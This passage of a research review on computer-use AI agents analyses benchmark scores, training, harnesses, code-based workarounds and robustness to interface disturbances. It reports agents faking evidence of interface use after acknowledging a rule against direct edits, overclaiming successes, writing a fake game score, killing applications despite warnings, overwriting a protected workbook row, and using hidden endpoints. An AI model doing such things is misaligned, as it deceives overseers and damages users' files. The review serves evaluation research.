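| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5 | 62.1 | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2 | 72.6 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

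Both models first imitated successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the smaller one scored only about 53% after that stage. Its whole gain therefore came from reinforcement learning, which raised its score to match that of an untrained model more than ten times its size.

The WebArena results show that some of the skill carried over to websites not in the training set. But the gains there were much smaller, especially for the larger model, which gained 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified and only 2.0 on WebArena. A point may be harder to earn on one test than the other, so the ratio of the two gains isn't an exact measure of transfer.

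Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model from the same starting point on roughly 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 practice tasks. The largest set gave the best result, with no sign of levelling off. They tested variety separately, by having the model imitate Claude's successful runs. Going from 10 applications to 80, with 3,000 runs each time, gave a modest improvement, and doubling the runs to 6,000 gave a substantially larger one. The team says that more runs alone couldn't have replaced the added variety, but this is untested because it never tried 6,000 runs on 10 applications. It also ran each of its largest reinforcement learning experiments only once.

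ByteDance's results suggest a similar gain. UI-TARS-2, trained with reinforcement learning over many turns, scored 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified, against 41.8% for a version from July 2025. This comparison is looser because the two versions may differ in other ways. Practice is also becoming more efficient. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reuses running software between attempts, which allows more attempts in the same time with similar gains from training.

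### More steps and longer reasoning

Agents also had more time to work, as step budgets on OSWorld grew from 15 to 100 or more. Success rates on OSWorld-Verified, in percent, show how much this helped:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Operator's model | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
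| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |

Every model gained from the first increase in the step budget, but only o3 and Sonnet 4.5 clearly gained from the second. Extra steps help only a model that can stay on task, so part of the benefit of larger budgets depends on better models.

Sonnet 4.5's 62.9% is about 51 points above the best score in the original 2024 study. At the original limit of 15 steps, the gap is about 31 points, so the larger step budget accounts for roughly 20 of the 51. This is a rough estimate because XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark in between.

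On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Higher completion rates came with longer reasoning. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.7 about 150,000 for a completion rate of 18.2%, and Opus 4.8 about 225,000 for 20.6%. It estimates that each additional percentage point took 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task. This estimate compares different models, so it mixes the effect of longer reasoning with differences in skill. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned for longer, only its partial score rose.

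### Several actions in one turn

XLANG Lab tested two Claude models on OSWorld 2.0 with and without batching:

| Model | Actions per turn | Binary completion | Partial score | Average actions | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 |
| Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 |

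With batching, Opus 4.7 took almost twice as many actions in about half as many turns, while producing the same amount of text. It completed about five more of the 108 tasks, although its partial score hardly changed. Opus 4.8 completed only about two more, which could easily be chance, but its partial score rose by 5.5 points. Batching probably helps, but these results don't show how much or why.

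Models can also learn to batch actions without direct encouragement. During reinforcement learning, the smaller CUA-Gym model went from about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its attempts became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance. Wang and colleagues think the step limit caused this, because attempts that finished within the limit received more reward. The model batched predictable sequences, such as clicking File, Export and PDF, but not actions whose results it needed to see.

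### Choosing among attempts

With GPT-5, Simular's Agent S3 gained 7.3 points on OSWorld-Verified by submitting the attempt it judged best out of ten.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the same combination completed 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, so a perfect judge would have roughly doubled the gain. The method multiplies the cost and needs a computer that can be copied, so it can't be used with many real accounts.

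Making multiple attempts at each task also can't explain the highest scores, since every verified result above Agent S3's best of 72.6% came from a single attempt.

### Harnesses and a broken zoom tool

The harness can change the score by about ten points even when the model and step budget stay the same. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 steps, Agent S3 scored 66.0% in single attempts, UiPath's agent 67.1%, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent 74.5% and VLAA-GUI, from a university lab, 76.3%. Three of the four harnesses let the model run code, but UiPath's didn't and still scored slightly higher than Agent S3, so access to code doesn't explain the whole range.

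Small changes to the test setup raised Opus 4.7's score on OSWorld-Verified, though the model stayed the same. The software vendor Vellum, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool and raised the model's output token limit. Anthropic then restated the score as 82.8%. LLM Stats gives the earlier figure as 78.0%.

Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% with the updated harness, which is 5.4 points above the old figure for Opus 4.7 but only 0.6 above the restated one. Almost 90% of the apparent progress between the two models therefore came from the harness. Anthropic improved the view of small buttons and added room for reasoning at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. Opus 4.8 is still the better agent on longer work, completing more OSWorld 2.0 tasks than Opus 4.7 both with and without batching.

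### Better general models

In July 2025, XLANG Lab compared o3's score of 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified with about 5% for GPT-4o. The lab took the gap as a sign that better general training and reasoning improve computer use even in models not trained specifically for it. If that is right, general progress added about 18 percentage points without a separate model to locate where to click.

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed also raised scores, but by varying amounts. GTA1 scored 53.1% with o3 and 63.4% with GPT-5, both at 100 steps. GTA1's harness already included its own grounding method, so much of the improvement probably came from better planning. In Agent S3, replacing GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 raised the single-attempt score by only 3.4 points.

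The biggest gain was across successive Anthropic models. At 100 steps, without code or an accessibility tree, scores rose from 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 41.4% for Sonnet 4, 62.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6. XLANG Lab ran or verified all four tests, though it may have updated the harness between them. The newer models clearly account for most of the 36.5-point rise, but Anthropic may have improved them through general training, interface training or both.

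The main comparisons on OSWorld-Verified, in percent, are these:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi-7B added to find targets | o3, 100 steps | 23.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2 | 72.6 | 10.4 |
| 15 steps to 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 62.9 | 20.0 |
| One attempt to the best of ten | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 7.3 |
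| Agent S3 to VLAA-GUI | Claude Opus 4.5, 100 steps | 66.0 | 76.3 | 10.3 |
| Zoom tool and token limit | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 4.8 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | GTA1, 100 steps | 53.1 | 63.4 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6 | 100 steps, interface only | 35.6 | 72.1 | 36.5 |

These gains add up to about 128 points, but the best score rose by only 78 between 2024 and 2026, because the gains overlap and depend on one another. A grounding model that added 28 points to o3's score would add little to that of GPT-6 Astra, which already clicks accurately, and allowing 100 steps does little for an agent that keeps missing the button. We therefore can't assign each cause a fixed share of the rise.

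I think better models produced most of the gains, while larger step budgets and better harnesses added perhaps ten to twenty points at various times. Grounding mattered most in 2024 and 2025, when it limited agents more than anything else did.

### The missing training data

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pre-training (initial training on large amounts of data), reinforcement learning and alignment. It also mentions targeted training for professional environments, but doesn't say how much of that training used graphical interfaces or which programs it covered. Astra's 15.8-point gain on ScreenSpot-Pro could have come from better general vision, training on millions of labelled screenshots, or both.

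Even o3 is an uncertain example of a model without interface training, since OpenAI hasn't published its training data either. For the open models, published training explains only part of the scores. The larger Qwen3.5 model scored 62.2% before any training on CUA-Gym tasks, so the published experiment explains only the 10.4 points it gained afterward. The team's imitation stage also used runs by Claude, whose own training is unpublished.

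### Which causes each view needs

If agents are broadly competent, their gains should come mainly from general progress in the underlying models and from interface training that carries over to new programs. GTA1's gain from GPT-5 and the improvement on WebArena after CUA-Gym training both fit this explanation. But the base models may already have seen the programs used in these tests.

The skeptics' case depends on practice with familiar software being the main cause of the gains. OpenCUA's jump after training on recordings supports this explanation, as does the much smaller gain on WebArena than on OSWorld-Verified. o3's result is harder for them to explain, if it really had no special training, because adding a small grounding model was enough to raise its score to 51.0%. An agent that mostly repeated familiar sequences of clicks should not have gained so much from clicking more accurately.

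If agents are able but unreliable, most of the gains should have come from making existing abilities dependable. Choosing among ten attempts does that, and so, largely, does GRPO, which learns from tasks on which some attempts do better than others. But greater reliability can't explain all the gains. GPT-5 in Agent S3 completed only about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, while Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with one try at each. So on probably at least 8% of all the tasks, Fable 5 succeeded where GPT-5 had failed every time, although the harnesses differed.

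A laboratory could largely settle the question by training two copies of the same base model, one with interface data and one without, and testing both on programs absent from both training sets. None of the leading companies has published such a comparison.

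## Whether agents use the interface or work around it

OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 grade the final state, so an agent that rewrites a file with a script usually gets the same credit as one that edits it in the program's window. Agents can often take such a route, and a high score can be attributed to better clicking only if the agent achieved it by clicking. The more of its score an agent gets from scripts, the less useful that score is for judging how well it can use software that can only be operated through its interface.

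### One spreadsheet task done two ways

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value from the cell above. The spreadsheet is already open in LibreOffice Calc, a free alternative to Excel.

To fill each blank in a 120-cell spreadsheet range with the value above it, an agent working through the interface takes a screenshot, finds an empty cell in column B, selects it and the cell above, and presses Ctrl+D to copy the value down. It then looks for the next blank, scrolling when the rows run off the screen. It does the same in the other three columns and saves the file, leaving unfilled any blanks it overlooked.

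Alternatively, the agent can find out which file is open, load it in Python and run a short loop:

```python
for column in "BCDE":
    for row in range(2, 31):
        cell = sheet[f"{column}{row}"]
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet[f"{column}{row - 1}"].value
```

The loop goes down each column and copies a value into every empty cell from the row above. It handles consecutive blanks correctly because it fills each one before it reaches the next. The agent then saves the file without having looked at the grid.

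Some programs also accept direct requests. A person can install an extension in the code editor VS Code by clicking through its menus or by typing one command, and another OSWorld task accepts either method. Clicking a "Book" button on a website typically sends a message to an address on the company's server, known as an API endpoint. An agent that finds the address can send the message itself.

These shortcuts have their own risks. After the script runs, Calc may still show the old version of the spreadsheet, and saving from there would overwrite the script's changes. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent edited the files inside a Word document, opened the document in LibreOffice and saw the old text because the program had kept an earlier copy. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the correct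 file with a stale one.

### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI estimated how many OSWorld tasks allow such shortcuts. One of its researchers went through all 361 tasks that testers normally use, and a second reviewed a random sample. They judged that about 15% needed only a terminal, where people type commands, and that commands and Python scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

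In May 2026 Bowen Wang tried this out in *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026). Wang installed two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on the OSWorld-Verified machines and passed them the task instructions without adding any special method for controlling the screen. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Screen-based agent | Coding agent | Coding agent, after audit |
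|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 49.9 | 68.5 |

Before the audit, the scores were slightly above Epoch AI's 45%. The audit added about 18 points to each, which suggests that the official checks reject a good deal of valid work done in an unexpected way. The screen-based scores have not been audited, so the remaining gap of seven to ten points may understate the true difference.

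Li, Zhou and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, changing only the tools and keeping the model (GPT-5.5), tasks and machine the same. One agent worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The other used only commands and code, including code that controlled the browser, and never saw the screen. The same AI judge graded both by inspecting the machine's final state, and people reviewed its reasoning. The code agent passed 79.1% of the tasks in an average of 14.3 turns, while the screenshot agent passed 77.3% in an average of 29.0.

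The small difference in accuracy means little, partly because the judge could miss a correct refusal by the screen-based agent on an impossible task. The two routes also suited different programs:

| Program | Code, pass rate | Screen, pass rate | Code, turns | Screen, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
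| Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Several programs | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |

The gaps are about four tasks in GIMP and two in Writer, too small to be reliable. The saving in turns is much clearer. *OpenComputer* (2026) also found that working through code was faster but less successful. On tasks suited to both methods, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds, compared with 622 for the same model using the screen and 288 for GPT-5.4, also using the screen. The two screen-based agents passed 73.0% and 75.2% of the tasks, more than Claude Code did.

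A high OSWorld score can't by itself establish skill with graphical interfaces if an agent can pass about four fifths of the benchmark without seeing the screen. The leaderboard that Yutori reproduces helps a little, because it marks which entries had a separate channel for code. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without one. But an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI's researchers saw agents with no code tool download programming packages, and in one run Claude Sonnet 4 installed two to build a table of contact details.

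### The routes agents choose

Earlier agents worked around the interface less often. In October 2025, *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tools for controlling programs directly, alongside the usual screen, but no model scored above 36.6% on its measure of tool use. By July 2026, developers were building agents to combine screen actions with direct commands. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where typed commands made up 40.7% of its actions. The share was 55.1% on the longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0.

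Models differ greatly in how much they use the graphical interface. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct requests to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to that kind of work and about 37% to the graphical interface. In a separate count of the main strategy used in each task, code came first in 71.3% of GPT-5.5's runs but only 13.9% of Opus 4.7's. Opus most often mixed code and clicking, in 47.2% of its runs. GPT-5.5 itself assigned these labels from reports on the runs, and people checked them. Because there was only one run per task, the labels describe tendencies and don't show which strategy works better.

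The benchmark's team also found that in 72 of 216 runs, or about 33%, an agent hit an obstacle and forced its way past the visible interface. Opus 4.7 accounted for 45 of these runs and GPT-5.5 for 27, even though Opus 4.7 clicked more, because this category covers much more than coding. Opus 4.7 altered the system around the application in 35 runs, and each model forcibly closed programs in about a dozen. One agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

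Changing a program's internal data, calling hidden endpoints and reusing a login session to act outside the page come closest to skipping the interface entirely. These bypasses were rarer, occurring in at most 19 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and nine of Opus 4.7's.

In one run, GPT-5.5 gradually bypassed the interface of a travel site where it had been asked to find a Paris hotel and select a suite. A moving pop-up got in the way and some buttons didn't respond, so the agent began searching the site's source code. It had found the hidden endpoints by step 102 and was using one to open the checkout by step 135, and the run received full marks.

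### When a direct edit does damage

Some of a program's rules apply only to changes made through its interface. For example, a spreadsheet program can block edits to a locked cell, but a script that rewrites the file directly bypasses that block.

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an accountant asks the agent to complete a purchase-order workbook using a manager's messages. GPT-5.5 edited the XML, the structured text inside the workbook file, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface and left the workbook's structure intact, but it still failed because it missed an approval that arrived late.

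A direct edit can also produce something that looks right but is hard to use. For a presentation task that called for a Morph transition, which moves objects smoothly from one slide to the next, GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered images, so the user could have watched the animation but not edited it.

Some agents work around the interface and fake evidence that they used it. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 agent that had to reorder a document's sections with the Navigator panel in LibreOffice Writer and supply screenshots of the panel in use. The agent acknowledged that it wasn't allowed to edit the file directly, but did so anyway and staged pictures of unrelated dialog boxes to pass as the Navigator. A judge that looked only at finished work passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the *WeaveBench* tasks. When the judge also examined how the agent had done the work, the figure fell to 33.3%.

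### What the screen costs

The best cost figures come from Artificial Analysis, which repeated its 52 office tasks with the same briefs and files but took away the browser, leaving the models only tools to run code, view an image and finish the task. The top models scored two to three points higher without the browser. GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.087 per attempt with code and $0.17 in the browser, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. Using code saved more on the firm's longer banking tasks, about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

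Agents probably score higher with code because they read values more accurately. A script gets the exact value of a cell from the file. In the browser, misread screens caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models the firm audited. The comparison is slightly unfair to code, because some briefs named actions in the Office interface, such as pressing Ctrl+X to cut, and the firm left them unchanged.

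Yet the same top models reached 97% or 98% from screenshots alone. At least in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, they don't need the shortcut.

### Good judgment or avoidance

Steelman Labs argues that "interface-using agents mostly avoid the interface" because they are bad at operating it, and that clicking properly would be cheaper, faster and more reliable. In one of its examples from OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket by sending a request straight to the server.

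The office study contradicts this as a general explanation, because its models could click very well and code was still cheaper and more accurate. An accountant who is skilled in Excel would use a formula or a macro rather than fill 120 cells by hand. The company's statement that agents bypassed most OSWorld 2.0 tasks is also too strong, because Opus 4.7 seldom used code as its main method.

But the hotel booking fits Steelman Labs' account well. GPT-5.5 spent dozens of steps searching the website's source code for hidden endpoints, a very inefficient way to choose a room, and did so only after the ordinary route had failed. Similarly, in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 inserted a script that scanned the game's pixels and pressed the keys. Steelman Labs shows that Opus 4.7 tried to write a score of 150 into the same game's data. Unlike the office tasks, these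 tasks demand quick reactions on a moving screen. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six such tasks in OSWorld 2.0, apparently at least two of them by avoiding the need for quick reactions.

The benchmark's analysis labels GPT-5.5's game run "Untested" for this reason, although the run still counts towards its score. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants the result, but it matters to someone who plans to use the agent on other software.

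### Software that offers only a screen

Scripts and hidden requests don't work on old systems that accept no outside commands, or on programs that staff reach through a remote window that transmits only an image. If an agent earned its benchmark score mainly with these methods, the score is a poor predictor of how it will perform on such software.

*WeaveBench* has 114 tasks chosen because they need both the screen and the command line. In one, the agent has to play a desktop game to find a fault in how it behaves, then repair the game's code. The best combination, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 41.2% of the tasks. With only the screen or only the command line, no model passed more than 3.5%. Those low scores are partly due to the selection of tasks that need both. The screen-only runs failed because screenshots filled the model's memory before the work was done.

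In the team's own results, GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% of the design tasks, its best result in any field, and 33.3% of the 3D tasks, compared with 21.4% in web development. These results don't support the team's conclusion that the graphical side holds agents back, which is based on the claim that every capable model did worst in 3D work and design, the two most visual fields.

A direct test of interface skill has to prevent agents from working around the interface. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) allows its screen-based agents to click, drag, scroll and type, and forbids them to run code, use system commands or edit files. But it enforces these limits through the prompt, and the Navigator case shows that an agent can acknowledge such a rule and still break it. Artificial Analysis used a more reliable method in its browser runs by giving the models no tool for running code or opening files directly. Using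 that method with unfamiliar programs that have moving screens would be a much harder test of Steelman Labs' explanation than Excel is.

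## Pop-ups, delays and other disturbances of the interface

Most tests give agents a tidier screen than people usually work with. In daily use, a cookie notice may cover a button, a page may load slowly, or an incoming call may take over the display. These disturbances don't change the task, so they test fairly directly whether agents are broadly competent or rely on familiar patterns.

### What a disturbance can break

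Suppose an agent has to submit an expense form. The noise categories in *RealGUINoise* correspond to four ways in which the interface could get in its way:

- Perception: a cookie notice covers the Submit button, so the agent can't see it.
- Timing: the page is still loading when the harness takes the screenshot, so the agent sees an empty form.
- Response: a single click only highlights the button, and the form needs a double-click.
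- Meaning: a banner above the form has its own Submit button, which signs the user up for a newsletter.

Closing the notice or waiting a few seconds solves the first two problems. The double-click is harder, because the agent has to notice that nothing happened and try something else. With the banner, a click registers but does the wrong thing.

Sun and colleagues' AgentHijack benchmark sorts disturbances by the part of the decision process they change. A pop-up changes the observation O. A stray click changes the transition T, because the next state no longer depends only on what the agent did. A lost network connection changes the state S. The goal and the agent's available actions stay the same. Malicious pop-ups are a separate security problem, because an attacker can keep adapting them to an agent's weaknesses.

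### One model in several frameworks

The September 2026 benchmark *RealGUINoise* has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on Android phones, with 42 types of noise. The web tasks use saved copies of real websites, including Google, the BBC and Amazon, with the noise built into the pages. The phone tasks use open-source apps with altered source code.

The team tested seven agent frameworks, each with its own way of reading the screen and issuing actions. Six ran on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted each task three times without noise and three times with it, with at most ten steps per attempt. It got credit for a task in each condition if any of the three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 also judged the runs, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 94% of a sample.

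Every framework did worse with noise. The table gives the results in percent, with a dash where the paper shows the figure only in a chart. The relative loss is the drop divided by the clean score.

| Framework | Platform | Clean | With noise | Relative loss | Relative loss, visual noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Web | – | – | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6 | 71.4 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
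| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3 | 17.9 | 42.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Computer Use | Web | – | – | – | 6.6 |
| Browser Use | Web | – | – | – | 41.4 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0 | 25.7 | 35.8 | 12.5 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0 | 8.6 | 78.6 | 62.5 |

The relative losses make some frameworks look more different than they are. WebVoyager's relative loss is two and a half times that of Self-Operating Computer because WebVoyager started from a much lower score. In absolute terms, WebVoyager dropped 13.4 points and Self-Operating Computer 14.2.

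The two phone agents make a better comparison, since they used the same model and each completed 14 of 35 tasks without noise. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent three. So the model alone doesn't determine how well an agent copes with noise, and developers could probably reduce the losses without waiting for a better model.

It's much harder to tell which part of the framework matters. AppAgent chooses from a list of labelled screen elements, whereas Mobile-Agent-E clicks at coordinates and also reviews the result of each action. Across the benchmark, agents that clicked at coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5% under visual noise, while those that chose elements lost 20.0% to 62.5%. This is surprising because element references survive layout changes, but a list of elements may include a button that a banner is covering. The frameworks also differ in many other ways. OpenManus,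 for instance, received no screenshots in this test, which probably explains why visual noise hardly affected it.

The team also measured how much noise changed an agent's route. It counted the steps it would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to align the noisy run with the clean one, and divided by the length N of the clean run:

action difference rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a clean run takes five steps and the noisy run replaces one of them and adds three, the rate is 4/5, or 0.8. The averages by category were:

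| What the noise affects | Relative loss | Action difference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Meaning | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Response to an action | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Perception | 16.0% | 1.15 |

Visual noise caused the smallest loss but the largest detours. Agents often found a way around it, for example by searching for a pop-up's tiny close button. Even when both the clean and the noisy run succeeded, the average detour rate was 0.81. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same measure for two clean runs, because agents often vary their route even when nothing has changed.

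Timing may look worst partly because two phone disturbances, an incoming call and a notification, each caused a relative loss of 100%. With 35 phone tasks and seven types of phone noise, each type covers only about five tasks. The ten-step limit also makes delays more harmful, since an agent waiting for a slow page can use up a step each time it checks the screen.

Noise also made agents less safe. The share of runs in which Claude Computer Use took no unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the biggest drop among the web agents, although visual noise had hardly reduced its success rate. For AppAgent, the share fell from 100% to 54.3%.

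In one search task, the disturbance was a fake search box. An agent typed its query there, clicked the box's icon when the Enter key did nothing, and landed on a page that read "You are hijacked!" It went back but never found the calorie count, which it had read from Google's results in the run without the fake box. A fake search box is closer to a trick than to a cookie notice, so the safety scores partly measure how easily agents are deceived.

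### Nine disturbances on OSWorld

Sun and colleagues applied nine disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, producing 3,321 disturbed tasks. They tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows success rates in percent for six of these models, and for UI-TARS-1.5-7B with the team's remedy.

| Disturbance | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-TARS-72B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B with remedy |
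|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 27.8 |
| Pop-ups | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Changed screen resolution | 4.8 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Stray marks on the screen | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 23.3 | 27.3 |
| Subtitles | 3.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Overlapping windows | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
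| Accidental click | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 24.4 |
| Minimised window | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 20.8 | 24.5 |
| No network | 4.2 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Login request | 3.3 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 20.2 |

Pop-ups lowered scores the most, cutting the nine models' average from 11.1% to 5.6%. Login requests cut it to 5.9%, but subtitles only to about 9.6%.

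The results for the general models are weak evidence, because those models completed few of the tasks even on a clean screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 4.2% in this test but 27.1% in XLANG Lab's 15-step test of the repaired OSWorld, so the setup evidently didn't suit it. With pop-ups, it completed 1.4%, or about ten fewer tasks.

The results for the UI-TARS models, which were built to operate interfaces, are more informative. Of two small versions, the newer UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored higher than UI-TARS-7B on a clean screen (24.2% versus 16.2%) but lower with pop-ups (10.3% versus 13.1%), as the skeptics would predict.

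Sun and colleagues studied runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B and observed that visual clutter led it to act on the wrong part of the screen. It clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering its target, missed buttons after the resolution changed, and worked in the wrong window when several overlapped.

Second, unexpected events diverted the agent from its plan. An accidental click opened the Help menu while the agent was creating a Python file, and it turned its attention to the menu. When something else closed a window, the agent assumed its own last action had closed it.

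Third, it assumed that the computer was working properly at the start. It kept trying to use websites when there was no network connection, and kept going when the screen asked for a password it didn't have. A person without the password would also be stuck, but would presumably stop and say so. The team lists no human scores, so we can't tell how much harder a login request or a missing network connection makes the tasks themselves.

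### A second model to watch the screen

One part of the remedy is a variant of GRPO training in which the attempts in a group take place under different disturbances, so the model learns to prefer actions that work in a range of conditions. If every attempt in a group fails, the method swaps in a successful one from earlier in training so the model still has something to learn from.

The other part is an "onlooker", a second copy of the model that watches the computer. Before the task begins, it compares the screen with a list of known faults and requests a reset if it finds one. During the task, it writes a short description of each change, including changes that the agent didn't cause. This record makes the agent less likely to mistake a window closed by something else for its own error. Using a larger model as the onlooker improved the results further.

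Sun and colleagues report that the remedy raised the average score from 18.74% to 22.89%, but both averages include the undisturbed tasks, where the score also rose, by 3.6 points. On the nine disturbances alone, the average rose from 18.1% to 22.3%. Disturbances lowered the original model's score by about 25% relative to its score on undisturbed tasks, and the improved model's by about 20%, so most of the gain came from general improvement in the agent.

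Nearly all of the extra robustness came from pop-ups, where the score rose by 11.2 points, and login requests, where it rose by 9.7. On the other seven disturbances, the average gain was 2.4 points, less than the gain on a clean screen. The gain on login requests may come partly from the onlooker's ability to ask for a reset, which wouldn't help someone whose company requires a login. The 128 training tasks came from the benchmark itself, so the model may have been trained on some of the tasks later used to test it.

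### People and agents on the same disturbed pages

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the human comparison that such tests need by giving the same pages to computer-science graduate students. The team used AI to build ten websites with 149 tasks, then ran each task in one undisturbed version and six disturbed ones. Agents received screenshots and the page's source code, and could take up to 100 steps.

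The students passed every check in every version. The averages for the eight models were much lower:

| Version | Checks passed by agents | Agents' average steps | People's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 53.9% | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| Decoys and clutter in the source code | 49.8% | 63.5 | 7.0 |
| Text resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% | 63.7 | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random | 46.1% | 66.5 | 10.3 |
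| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 87.0 | 7.8 |
| Double-click needed, no notice | 26.2% | 90.7 | 7.7 |

In the version with random failures, each click or text entry had a 35% chance of doing nothing. Someone who repeated every failed action would need about 7.0 / 0.65, or 10.8, steps, close to the 10.3 the students took. The agents averaged only about five more steps than before and passed fewer checks, so they evidently didn't retry as consistently.

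The agents had learned that a single click opens an item. In the double-click versions, a single click only selected the item, and opening it took a double-click. The students hardly slowed down. When the agents had to work out the new rule for themselves, they lost about half their score and often came close to the 100-step limit. A written notice helped some models much more than others. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 kept 71% of its undisturbed score and GPT-5.2 only 52%. The agents also reported their results less reliably, claiming up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

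This is the best evidence that agents are more brittle than people, because the human control shows that the changes were trivial. Its weak point is that even without disturbances, the agents failed almost half of the checks on pages that people finished in seven steps, and o4-mini beat both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Agents built on Opus 4.5 have completed 66% to 76% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, so something about the websites or the harness probably held the stronger models back.

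### Interruptions with consequences

Most benchmarks use pop-ups that disappear once the agent closes them. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the outcome depend on the agent's answer. It has 152 tasks in eight Android apps, with five kinds of interruption: system warnings such as low battery, network changes, crashes, permission requests, and prompts to update an app or give feedback.

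In one case, a navigation app asks for permission to use the phone's location. The correct response is to accept, which takes the agent to the settings menu, where it has to turn the permission on before it can return to the map. Refusing is the quickest way to dismiss the pop-up, but it closes the app and can end the task.

The benchmark triggers such requests at plausible moments, for example when the screen contains at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". It checks after every action whether the phone has reached the goal, so an agent can take a detour and still succeed. Success rates fell by up to 33% for the two models that Chen and colleagues highlight, UI-TARS-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B. Both are specialised models from 2025, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B is small enough to run on a phone.

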